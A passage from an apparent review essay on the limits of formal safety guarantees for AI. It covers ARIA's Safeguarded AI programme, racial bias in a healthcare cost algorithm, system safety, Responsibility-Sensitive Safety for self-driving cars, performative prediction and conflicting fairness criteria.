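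The programme changed course that November. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons for cancelling a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. He wanted to broaden the programme's verification tools instead, and suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

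ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it, and anyone who can run an open model can run it without a gatekeeper.

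In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that £18 million originally meant for training AI models has moved to the tools. She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, and a call for proposals open until 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or try to break them.

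There is good evidence that verification can work in this area. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. AI may reduce this effort. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program on its own, which would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test involved writing software, not proving it correct, so it supports her expectation only indirectly.

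ARIA attributes the change of course to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so the change does not show that the 2024 framework is mathematically wrong. It does, however, narrow the near-term goal. The guarantee for a verified firewall holds no matter which AI attacks it, but does not cover whether an AI system's own actions are safe. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check models of epidemics, the climate or the economy for consistency instead of correctness.

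Another part of the programme concerns whose preferences the specifications should express. People writing a specification for the power grid might have to weigh the risk of a blackout against the risk that an elderly person's heat pump switches off on a cold night. A verifier can only check compliance with the priority they choose. ARIA has invited research on how the people affected can deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known.

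The same strand covers trust between organisations. A regulator that receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe the proof applies to the system the company actually runs, but the company may want to keep details of that system private. Ammann also asks how institutions that adopt verified systems can remain accountable, so that people can still contest their decisions.

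## Why do formal guarantees rarely cover safety in social use?

ARIA is unusual in formal research on AI safety for considering whose preferences a specification should express. Most of the guarantees described so far cover a controller, a network or a sequence of tool calls, but not the hospital or court that uses it. Two literature reviews give some idea of how common this omission is, although neither was designed to measure it.

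### What two literature reviews counted

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research indexed in two large databases by 1 November 2023. They screened almost 2,800 papers, kept 383 and sorted them by method. The largest group, with 115 papers, developed algorithms and tested them on data. Another 86 trained or tested agents in simulation, and 34 offered mainly theoretical algorithms, with proofs but often no experiments. Only 7 papers tested systems in the real world, and these studied robots, such as those that work alongside people, rather than institutions that use AI.

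Proofs of any kind are thus uncommon across the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also name "sociotechnical AI safety" as an open question, by which they mean how to bring social, ethical and political considerations into technical research.

The review's counts do not show how many papers offer a guarantee that extends to social use. To find out, someone would have to check whether each theoretical paper, and each simulation paper with proofs, models the people around the system. The review also excluded papers tied to a very particular application unless they offered broader insights, so it might omit a study of one hospital's software. Its search terms required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which could miss work on discrimination that uses other words.

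Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, collected 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. All came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Software that groups abstracts by topic put 32 of the papers in a cluster about alignment as a set of safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests even when users try to trick the model. Researchers in this cluster typically use scoring rules and collections of harmful prompts to check whether models meet the constraints, which gives test results but no proof. Dönmez and Falenska did not count guarantees of any kind or ask whether the systems had harmed anyone in use.

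The guarantees themselves are better evidence that they rarely cover safety in social use. The robot's certificate covers readings from eleven laser beams, and the chatbot benchmark covers points in a box around some reworded sentences. The people affected, if they appear at all, are usually in the assumptions.

### An accurate algorithm that harmed patients

A case from American healthcare shows how much harm can fall outside such guarantees. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as attention from specially trained nurses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's healthcare would cost, and the hospital in the study automatically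 put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At any given score, the two groups cost about the same, but the Black patients were much sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lower spending to structural inequalities in the United States.

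Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until both groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions would not have helped. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic condition costs $2,500 a year for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients, and that the programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. Even if the predictions were perfect, White patients would need four conditions to be admitted and Black patients would need five.

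An algorithm like this one could satisfy guarantees from most of the families described earlier and still do the same harm:

- *A bound on risk.* The expected error in predicting cost stays below a set limit, separately for Black and White patients.
- *A Seldonian constraint.* With 95% probability, the average error differs between the groups by less than a set amount. Thomas and colleagues imposed this kind of constraint on predictions of students' grades.
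- *A hyperproperty.* Two patients who differ only in their recorded race always get the same score. The real algorithm met this condition automatically, because race was not one of its inputs.
- *A verified property of a network.* Adding a diagnosis to a patient's record never lowers the score.
- *A rule on traces.* The programme never admits a patient before someone with a higher score.

Each of these either treats cost as the right answer or takes the score as given. A specification that includes health could instead require, for example, that among patients with the same score, the average number of chronic conditions differ by at most 0.1 between the two groups. The actual gap at the cut-off was 1.0, so a Seldonian safety test with enough data would have rejected the algorithm.

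Formal tools could therefore have caught the problem, but only after someone thought to compare health with cost. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that using cost as a proxy concealed it. When Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer tried a target that combined cost with health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. This measure is still imperfect, because a patient who cannot afford to see a doctor may have an unrecorded illness and would look healthy by either standard.

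### Accidents without a failed part

Kroll and colleagues base their wider argument on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents happen in complex systems such as aircraft and power plants. Its researchers regard safety as an emergent property, one that is easy to describe for a whole system but hard to express in terms of its parts. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies to AI the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, as the dosing program showed. Reliable parts can also cause harm together.

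Suppose a hospital has two programs that recommend paracetamol, one for pain and one for fever. Each provably keeps its own recommendation within an adult limit of 4,000 mg a day. Both recommend 3,000 mg to the same patient, who takes 6,000 mg even though each program has worked as guaranteed.

Interactions with people are harder to analyse because people adapt to the machine. In May 2016 a Tesla using its "Autopilot" feature in Florida hit a truck crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The company emphasised that drivers have to stay engaged. According to the US investigators whose report Dobbe quotes, the system could not identify a crossing truck, and its design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. A guarantee that the car is safe if the driver is watching the road would therefore assume behaviour that the car itself makes less likely.

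In such a system, better software can lead to more crashes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software misses 100 dangers per million miles and an attentive driver catches 99% of them, which leaves one crash per million miles. An improved version misses only 10, but drivers come to trust it and catch 80% of those, which leaves two crashes per million miles.

The form of the guarantee also affects who gets blamed. If the guarantee assumes that the driver is watching and the driver was not, the guarantee remains correct, so the fault appears to be the driver's. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb responsibility for a system they have little control over.

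Formal methods can handle the paracetamol case if an analyst models both programs together and requires the total dose to stay within 4,000 mg. Trying to prove that this limit holds would expose the overdose. Control engineers do something similar when they model two aircraft in a single game. Emergence does not rule out this approach, because a property that is awkward to state for the parts can still be provable for the whole system.

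System-safety researchers disagree about whether extra controls prevent accidents or cause new ones by making a system more complex. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson's view that a control can help if designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. By this standard, adding a runtime monitor to an agent without analysing how staff will react when the monitor blocks an action could make the system less safe.

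In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety goals make sense only for a particular context of use, so nobody can claim that a model is safe in isolation. The policy brief calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, which defines a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as interfaces and content filters, and leaves out the users.

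Guarantees about general-purpose components still seem useful. For example, a proof that a program never reveals a password is useful wherever the program runs, and it shortens the safety analysis of every system that includes the program. But someone still has to do the rest of that analysis for each use, and a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses.

### The people outside the boundary

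American courts often give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing if released before trial. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical scoring tool with a guarantee that, if the court uses certain thresholds, its treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a stated percentage. But judges do not always follow the tool's recommendations.

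Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and the tool recommends detaining 200 in each group, so the difference in recommended detention rates is zero. A judge detains everyone the tool recommends detaining, plus 5% of the other 800 people in group A and 20% of the other 800 in group B. That makes 240 detentions in group A and 360 in group B, a difference of 12 percentage points. The guarantee still holds for the tool's recommendations, but it doesn't cover the judge's decisions, which determine who is jailed.

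Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, one of five "abstraction traps" they identified in research on fair machine learning. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) applies the same five to research on AI safety and on autonomous machines that work with people. The table illustrates each trap with the hospital's dosing program.

| Trap | Mistake | Example |
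|---|---|---|
| Framing | The analysis leaves out people or institutions that affect the outcome | Nurses override some of the recommended doses |
| Portability | Designers reuse a system where social conditions are different | A program designed for a ward with a pharmacist goes to a clinic without one |
| Formalism | A formula replaces a concept whose meaning depends on procedure, context and debate | Equal error rates stand in for fair treatment |
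| Ripple effect | The analysis ignores how the technology changes its surroundings | The hospital stops employing the pharmacist |
| Solutionism | Designers assume that technology alone can solve the problem | The ward buys software when it needs more nurses |

Researchers fall into the framing trap partly because programmers value portable code, and a model that includes the habits of judges in one county may be wrong for the next. Selbst and colleagues object that techniques for moving a model between settings represent a new setting only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels. For example, reweighting calibration cases can correct for a clinic that treats more children, but it cannot represent a clinic where nobody checks prescriptions.

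The four-fifths ratio that Varshney used as a fairness condition is an example of the formalism trap, because a formula for the ratio leaves out the arguments that decide a discrimination case. The ratio comes from US guidance on employment discrimination, where it is only the first step. An employer who fails it can still argue that the hiring test relates to the job and that the business needs it. The applicant can then answer that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

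Selbst and colleagues write that fairness can again be a property of the whole system once an analysis includes the decisions of people and institutions. In the court example, assume that the judge follows every recommendation to detain and overrides at most 5% of the recommendations to release in each group. The judge then detains at most 40 extra people in either group, so the difference between the groups cannot exceed 4 percentage points. This guarantee covers the judge as well as the tool. The court can check the assumption by counting overrides. The 20% rate in group B violates it, so the guarantee would not apply.

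Some technical research already includes people in this way. Andrus and colleagues describe automated cars that predict other drivers' likely behaviour during a lane change and switch to a guaranteed safe manoeuvre if someone does something unexpected. They object that such work mostly covers one encounter at a time, while the effects of automated cars on traffic and road design get less scrutiny. Including those effects requires mathematical models of how society responds to a technology, which are much harder to justify than a limit on a judge's overrides.

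### Who decides what counts as harm

Even an analyst who models everyone involved must define what counts as harm, and people can disagree about that for good reasons. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) examines a 2018 dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched some of the members, and a disproportionate share of those, 40%, were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommended for such a high-risk task.

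Both could be right about the facts. Amazon could in principle prove that false matches stay below some rate at the recommended threshold. Such a proof would not settle whether the company is responsible when a police force chooses a lower threshold, or whether correcting a false match afterwards is good enough for the person it affected. Dobbe and colleagues observe that Amazon judged the service by what it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU judged it by whether it protected vulnerable communities.

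Other critics would reject any threshold. Dobbe and colleagues cite Luke Stark's argument that ranking facial features on a large scale will push any authority towards discriminatory policies. If Stark is right, proving that a system is more accurate offers no reassurance. Kroll and colleagues point out that fewer misclassifications can make surveillance more effective and therefore more harmful.

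Dobbe and colleagues do not think that numerical thresholds alone can settle such disputes. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when the options differ in kind and neither is better than the other. People then have to decide what they stand for. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give affected people ways to dissent while a system is being designed, trained and deployed.

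When nobody openly chooses what counts as safe, someone usually chooses by default. American car makers used to describe safety as a matter of "engineering, education and enforcement". Kroll and colleagues explain that engineering meant the design of roads, while education and enforcement were about drivers. This definition excluded injuries caused by the car's design, until Ralph Nader challenged it in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Something similar may be happening with language models. Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers working on safety constraints often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether they are valid or suit the people who will use the system. Without those checks, the people who built the dataset in practice decide what counts as safe.

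Informal safety work faces the same disagreements, and a formal specification at least lets people see whose view prevailed. Parties who disagree can also verify a system against several specifications and report which ones it meets, without first agreeing on which matters most. This helps only if the people affected can see the specification and have some power to change it, which is true of few people whose photographs are in a police database.

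### What researchers have reason to study

The "AUC" in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper stands for area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model distinguishes two kinds of cases. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Kroll and colleagues suggest that narrow technical solutions persist partly because metrics like this make them easy to evaluate. There is no equally convenient metric for whether nurses feel free to report a fault.

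Andrus and colleagues add that research communities gain authority over public problems by presenting them as technically solvable. The topics in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review fit this account. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers in data, which 110 papers addressed. This problem has a clear mathematical form and many standard tests.

But researchers may also choose such problems because they can make progress on them. For example, verifiers once struggled with the ACAS Xu problems and now solve them easily. Paper counts are consistent with both this explanation and one based on careers and prestige, and neither Kroll's group nor Andrus's offers evidence that could distinguish them.

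Companies do invest in organisational measures when these serve their interests. Large technology firms keep their services running through site reliability engineering, which combines software tools with rules for managers. Leaders agree in advance how much failure is acceptable, and teams delay new features if a service fails more than that. Kroll and colleagues present this as evidence that software companies can manage risk as other high-risk industries do. Companies have less incentive to prevent social harm, because an outage costs them money, whereas a vendor loses little when its algorithm keeps a sick patient out of a care programme.

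### How far the critics disagree with formal methods

In a 2022 chapter, Dobbe calls for larger models. A controller, whether human or automated, needs goals and safety constraints, ways to observe and act on the process it controls, and a model of that process. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. According to Dobbe, the system had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family. With such a model, its designers could have written constraints against unjustified accusations, including proper ways to contest a decision.

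One constraint of this kind has the same form as the payment rule for the shop's agent:

**G**(*reclaim* → **O** *hearing*)

That is, the authority never reclaims money from a family before holding a hearing. Temporal logic suits such rules. Selbst and colleagues criticise fairness formulas for focusing on outcomes when the law is mainly about procedure, and a rule on traces can describe a procedure. A runtime monitor could also enforce this rule by blocking the payment demand, but it could not check whether the official at the hearing listened.

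The critics' own remedies do not come with guarantees either. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceable decisions, participation by outsiders, and internal critics with real influence, but they warn that each of these can become an empty ritual. They also report little research on whether the documentation AI developers now produce improves safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Their informal judgement was correct, but pressure at NASA and its contractor outweighed it. A formal temperature limit might not have helped, since managers can waive limits.

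The definition of safety that Kroll and colleagues adopt is also close to the one used in verification. A safety claim, they write, is that the system will avoid losses in "*all* foreseen system and environmental states". Analysts can establish such a claim only relative to their assumptions and model. In a formal guarantee, the foreseen states would be part of the assumptions, and the absence of losses would be the specification.

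This definition is in one respect stricter than Guide 51's, which accepts a tolerable level of risk. Kroll and colleagues use "risk management" for keeping the probability of losses below a tolerable level, and reserve "safety" for the aim of eliminating losses. They report Leveson's view that the relevant probabilities are unknowable. Dobbe's chapter recommends combining learning systems with guarantees from control theory and with technical and social fail-safes. The form of safety claim these critics favor is closer to a proof that no trace breaks a rule than to a bound on average loss.

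Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to model. Verification researchers tend to choose a model small enough for a proof. System safety researchers start from the losses they want to prevent and extend the model to whatever contributes to them, which often makes it too large and imprecise to prove much about. For the care-management algorithm, the first approach could have produced a correct theorem about predicted costs, but the second would have been more likely to lead someone to ask why Black patients cost less.

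Extending the model could also create false confidence. Kroll and colleagues warn of this risk in hazard analysis, a procedure for finding the dangerous states of a whole system. The more detail an analysis includes, they say, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes it is safe. The same could happen with a proof that includes the judge or the nurses, because a court or hospital may find it more convincing than a proof about software alone, even if its assumptions about people are only guesses.

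## What happens when social aspects of safety are put into formulas?

Some researchers have mathematically defined matters that usually belong to law or ethics, such as what drivers owe one another, how to treat groups fairly, and what counts as harming someone. Others have modelled how people react to a system's predictions. This work has produced theorems, but to use them, someone has to choose numbers and baselines that cannot be derived mathematically.

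### A duty of care for cars

Drivers owe other people a duty of care under tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Courts decide case by case how much care is reasonable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving technology company Mobileye, turns this duty into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

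"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets the goal that a self-driving car never causes a crash. It does not try to guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it. The paper's rules also had to match how people understand the duty of care, allow normal driving, and be simple enough to verify. They formalise five pieces of common sense, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right of way is given, not taken".

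The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*₁ or harder, and the front car brakes at *b*₂ at most.

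Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 4 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s.
2. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop.
3. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 m to stop.
4. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

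Here the front car brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, and it is enough to compare their stopping points. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at *b*₁ or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a proof assistant to confirm that driving in a single lane under RSS is safe.

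RSS has similar rules for lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. If all road users follow them, no collisions can occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user responsible for a collision if that road user broke the rules. So when two road users with a clear view of each other collide, at least one of them is responsible.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines responsibility so that a car that always follows the rules is never responsible for an accident, though a court could still hold the car's maker liable. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that the common-sense principles behind the rules are informal, so nobody can strictly prove that a rule satisfies them.

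Under RSS, when something blocks the view, it may be that none of the vehicles in a collision is responsible for it. For example, a car might swerve at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, which the car following it then hits. The following car broke no rule, because under RSS it could assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The car that swerved broke a rule but was not in the collision.

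### Who chooses the numbers

Every number in the formula other than the speeds is an assumption about cars and drivers. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time in the example above. The last column shows how many cars per hour could use one lane if each were 5 m long and kept exactly the required distance.

| Change | Required distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
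| None | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,300 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |

The values in the last row would protect the rear car even if the front car hit a wall, but they would cut the lane's capacity by almost 30%. How much delay to accept for this protection is a political question. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

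The rules for hidden pedestrians require a similar choice. A car may assume that nobody will run out from behind a parked car faster than a set speed. If a child runs out faster than that and is hit, the car has still followed the rules. Assuming the worst about every parked car would bring traffic to a halt, so somebody has to decide how fast a child can reasonably be expected to run.

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's working group on automated driving, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), describes ways to find and check suitable values for the assumptions. This seems to leave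 developers to choose many of the values, although the 2017 paper called for regulators to do so.

### Koopman's criticisms

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine the physics behind RSS and list conditions that change how well a car brakes, including ice, slopes, curves and worn brakes. In their example, the safe distance between two cars at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each can brake. A car that always kept the longest distance would be useless in ordinary traffic.

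One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own proof and its own safe distance. This makes the proofs usable, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised which set it is in. A car that mistakes ice for dry road will still keep too short a distance. Intel, which tested RSS with Mobileye, funded the work and employs one of the authors.

They also found that the distance formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose *b*₁ is 8 and *b*₂ is 4 in the example above, so the formula requires only 1.25 m. In the first second, the front car travels 18 m and the rear car up to 21 m, so they can collide. The corrected formula requires 7.5 m. The original proof remains valid but does not cover this case, because it assumes that the front car brakes harder.

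Koopman also objects to using blame as a measure of safety. *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* describes a hypothetical robotaxi that brakes harder or less predictably than people do, so human drivers keep running into it. None of the crashes is its fault, but it has twice as many as a human driver, and its passengers get hurt just as badly.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would permit a robotaxi that brakes hard for a plastic bag. Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², stopping in 25 m. A driver following two seconds (40 m) behind at the same speed reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s². The driver needs 70 m to stop but has only 65 m, and hits the robotaxi. Because the robotaxi braked within the limit, RSS holds the driver responsible for following too closely.

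One defence of RSS is that its fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else made the mistake. This rule rewards some defensive driving but does not forbid needless braking. Koopman recommends recording both total crashes per mile and crashes for which the car was to blame, because comparing them would show whether robotaxis reduce harm or only shift the blame to people.

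Vehicles can cause harm without colliding with anything. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the San Francisco fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody has shown that these incidents injured anyone, but delaying a fire engine puts people at risk. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station can still satisfy a formula that defines safety as keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead.

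### People who respond to predictions

RSS assumes fixed limits on what other people do. In many settings, though, people's behaviour depends on the system. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in 2020. It is one reason the conditions that a statistical guarantee relies on may never become stable.

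Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it. A model θ\* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that θ\* itself produces:

θ\* = argmin over θ of E[*L*(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ\*)

Retraining a stable model on new data therefore leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

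ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If people respond too strongly, each retrained model may be further off than the last.

Suppose the bank predicts one default rate θ for all its customers, and the actual rate is 4% + 0.5θ. For squared error, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.5. If the bank starts by predicting 4%, the actual rate is 6%. It retrains and predicts 6%, and the actual rate rises to 7%. The predictions approach 8%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal. If ε were 1.2, the actual rate would go from 8.8% to 14.6% and keep rising for as long as the formula held.

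The bank's stable prediction of 8% is exactly right, but half of the defaults happen because of the interest it charges. If the bank had set its rates as if nobody would default, only 4% of borrowers would have defaulted. The stable prediction also doesn't have the smallest error. If each default counts as 1 and each repayment as 0, the average squared error is 0.074 at the stable prediction and 0.040 at a prediction of zero, because rarer defaults are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can pass a demanding test of whether its predictions match outcomes and still have the highest possible expected loss.

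So stability should not count as evidence of safety. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further, arguing that institutions should keep engaging with a system's effects instead of looking for an equilibrium. But the mathematics can help them do this. Someone at the bank who knew the formula for the default rate could predict how each interest policy would affect customers before trying it.

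Social effects are hard to put into a formula. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a model as an intervention and assumes that the model affects people only through the predictions they receive. Two models that give a customer the same score must then have the same effect on that customer. The assumption fails if customers learn that one model gives higher scores to people who close old accounts, and close theirs before it scores them.

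Tests of these models on real populations appear to be rare. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 case study of competition between mortgage lenders, but much of the other work it cites is theoretical. No study seems to have measured ε for a system in use and then checked whether retraining converged.

A warning that a pupil may drop out succeeds only if it leads someone to help the pupil stay in school, which makes the prediction false. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, cites an evaluation by Perdomo and others of a system that gives schools in Wisconsin such warnings. The system ranked pupils well by risk, but the evaluation could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation.

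### When a fairness rule lowers people's scores

Lending decisions affect customers' later chances, because people who default find it harder to borrow again. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) proved that a single round of decisions under common fairness rules can leave a group worse off in cases where a lender without such a rule would not have harmed it.

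In an invented example, repaying a loan raises a customer's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Group B has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, and a loan would raise their scores by 52.5 points on average. Another 20 have a 70% chance, which gives an average gain of 7.5 points. The other 60 have a 40% chance, which gives an average loss of 60 points.

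Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the 20 safest applicants. The rule requires it to approve the same share of group B as of group A, starting with the safest applicants.

| Share of group B approved | Average change in score across group B |
|---|---|
| 20% (no rule) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 70% | −6.0 |

The rule helps group B slightly if the bank approves 40% of group A, but harms group B if the bank approves 70%, because 30 people then receive loans that most of them cannot repay. Liu and colleagues work out when each of three standard criteria has these effects. They also find that fairness rules help in more cases when lenders make a certain kind of error in measuring applicants. For example, a bank that underestimates group B's chances of repaying lends it too little, so a rule that forces the bank to lend more is more likely to help.

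The result depends on using credit scores to measure welfare. A family that defaults may still have been right to borrow if the loan paid for urgent medical treatment. The average also hides differences within the group, since the 20 safest applicants gain the same amount under all three policies.

A lender can include the delayed effect in its specification. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF, that limits the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects, much as Seldonian constraints limit other undesirable behaviour. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such methods estimate the effect by reweighting records of what happened after earlier decisions. As with the hospital's calibration cases, this does not work for kinds of applicants that the old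 policy never approved.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Liu and colleagues compare fairness rules by their later effects, but some rules conflict even before anyone responds to a decision. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high-risk much more often than White defendants. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova explained how both claims could be true.

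Her argument uses four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. The miss rate *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. The predictive value *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false-positive rate *q* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. For a group of *N* people:

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − *m*)*pN* of them.
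2. These correct flags are a share *v* of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − *m*)*pN* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.
3. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

*q* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The false-positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the tool wrongly flags 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders in group A and 40 of the 800 in group B. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

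If the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, no design can make all three measures equal. A tool can still equalise any two of them, as the table shows for the same groups.

| Equal in both groups | Different | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value 80%, miss rate 20% | False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate 20%, false-positive rate 10% | Predictive value | 89% | 67% |
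| Predictive value 80%, false-positive rate 5% | Miss rate | 80% | 20% |

In the second row, the tool treats people alike if they behave alike, but a flag then means something different for each group, and a judge who knows this may treat the flags differently. In the third row, the tool misses four-fifths of the reoffenders in group A. Some of these combinations may also require deliberately making predictions worse for one group, for example by adding random errors.

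The identity implies that someone has to decide which kind of error matters most, but not that fairness is impossible or that every choice is equally good. A defendant who would not reoffend surely cares most about the false-positive rate, because a wrong flag can mean jail. A judge reading the score may care more about its predictive value.

The base rates are also questionable, because courts usually know about arrests, not crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher recorded rate even if they commit no more crimes than people elsewhere. Arrests would then be a misleading stand-in for crime, as cost was for health in the care-management algorithm.

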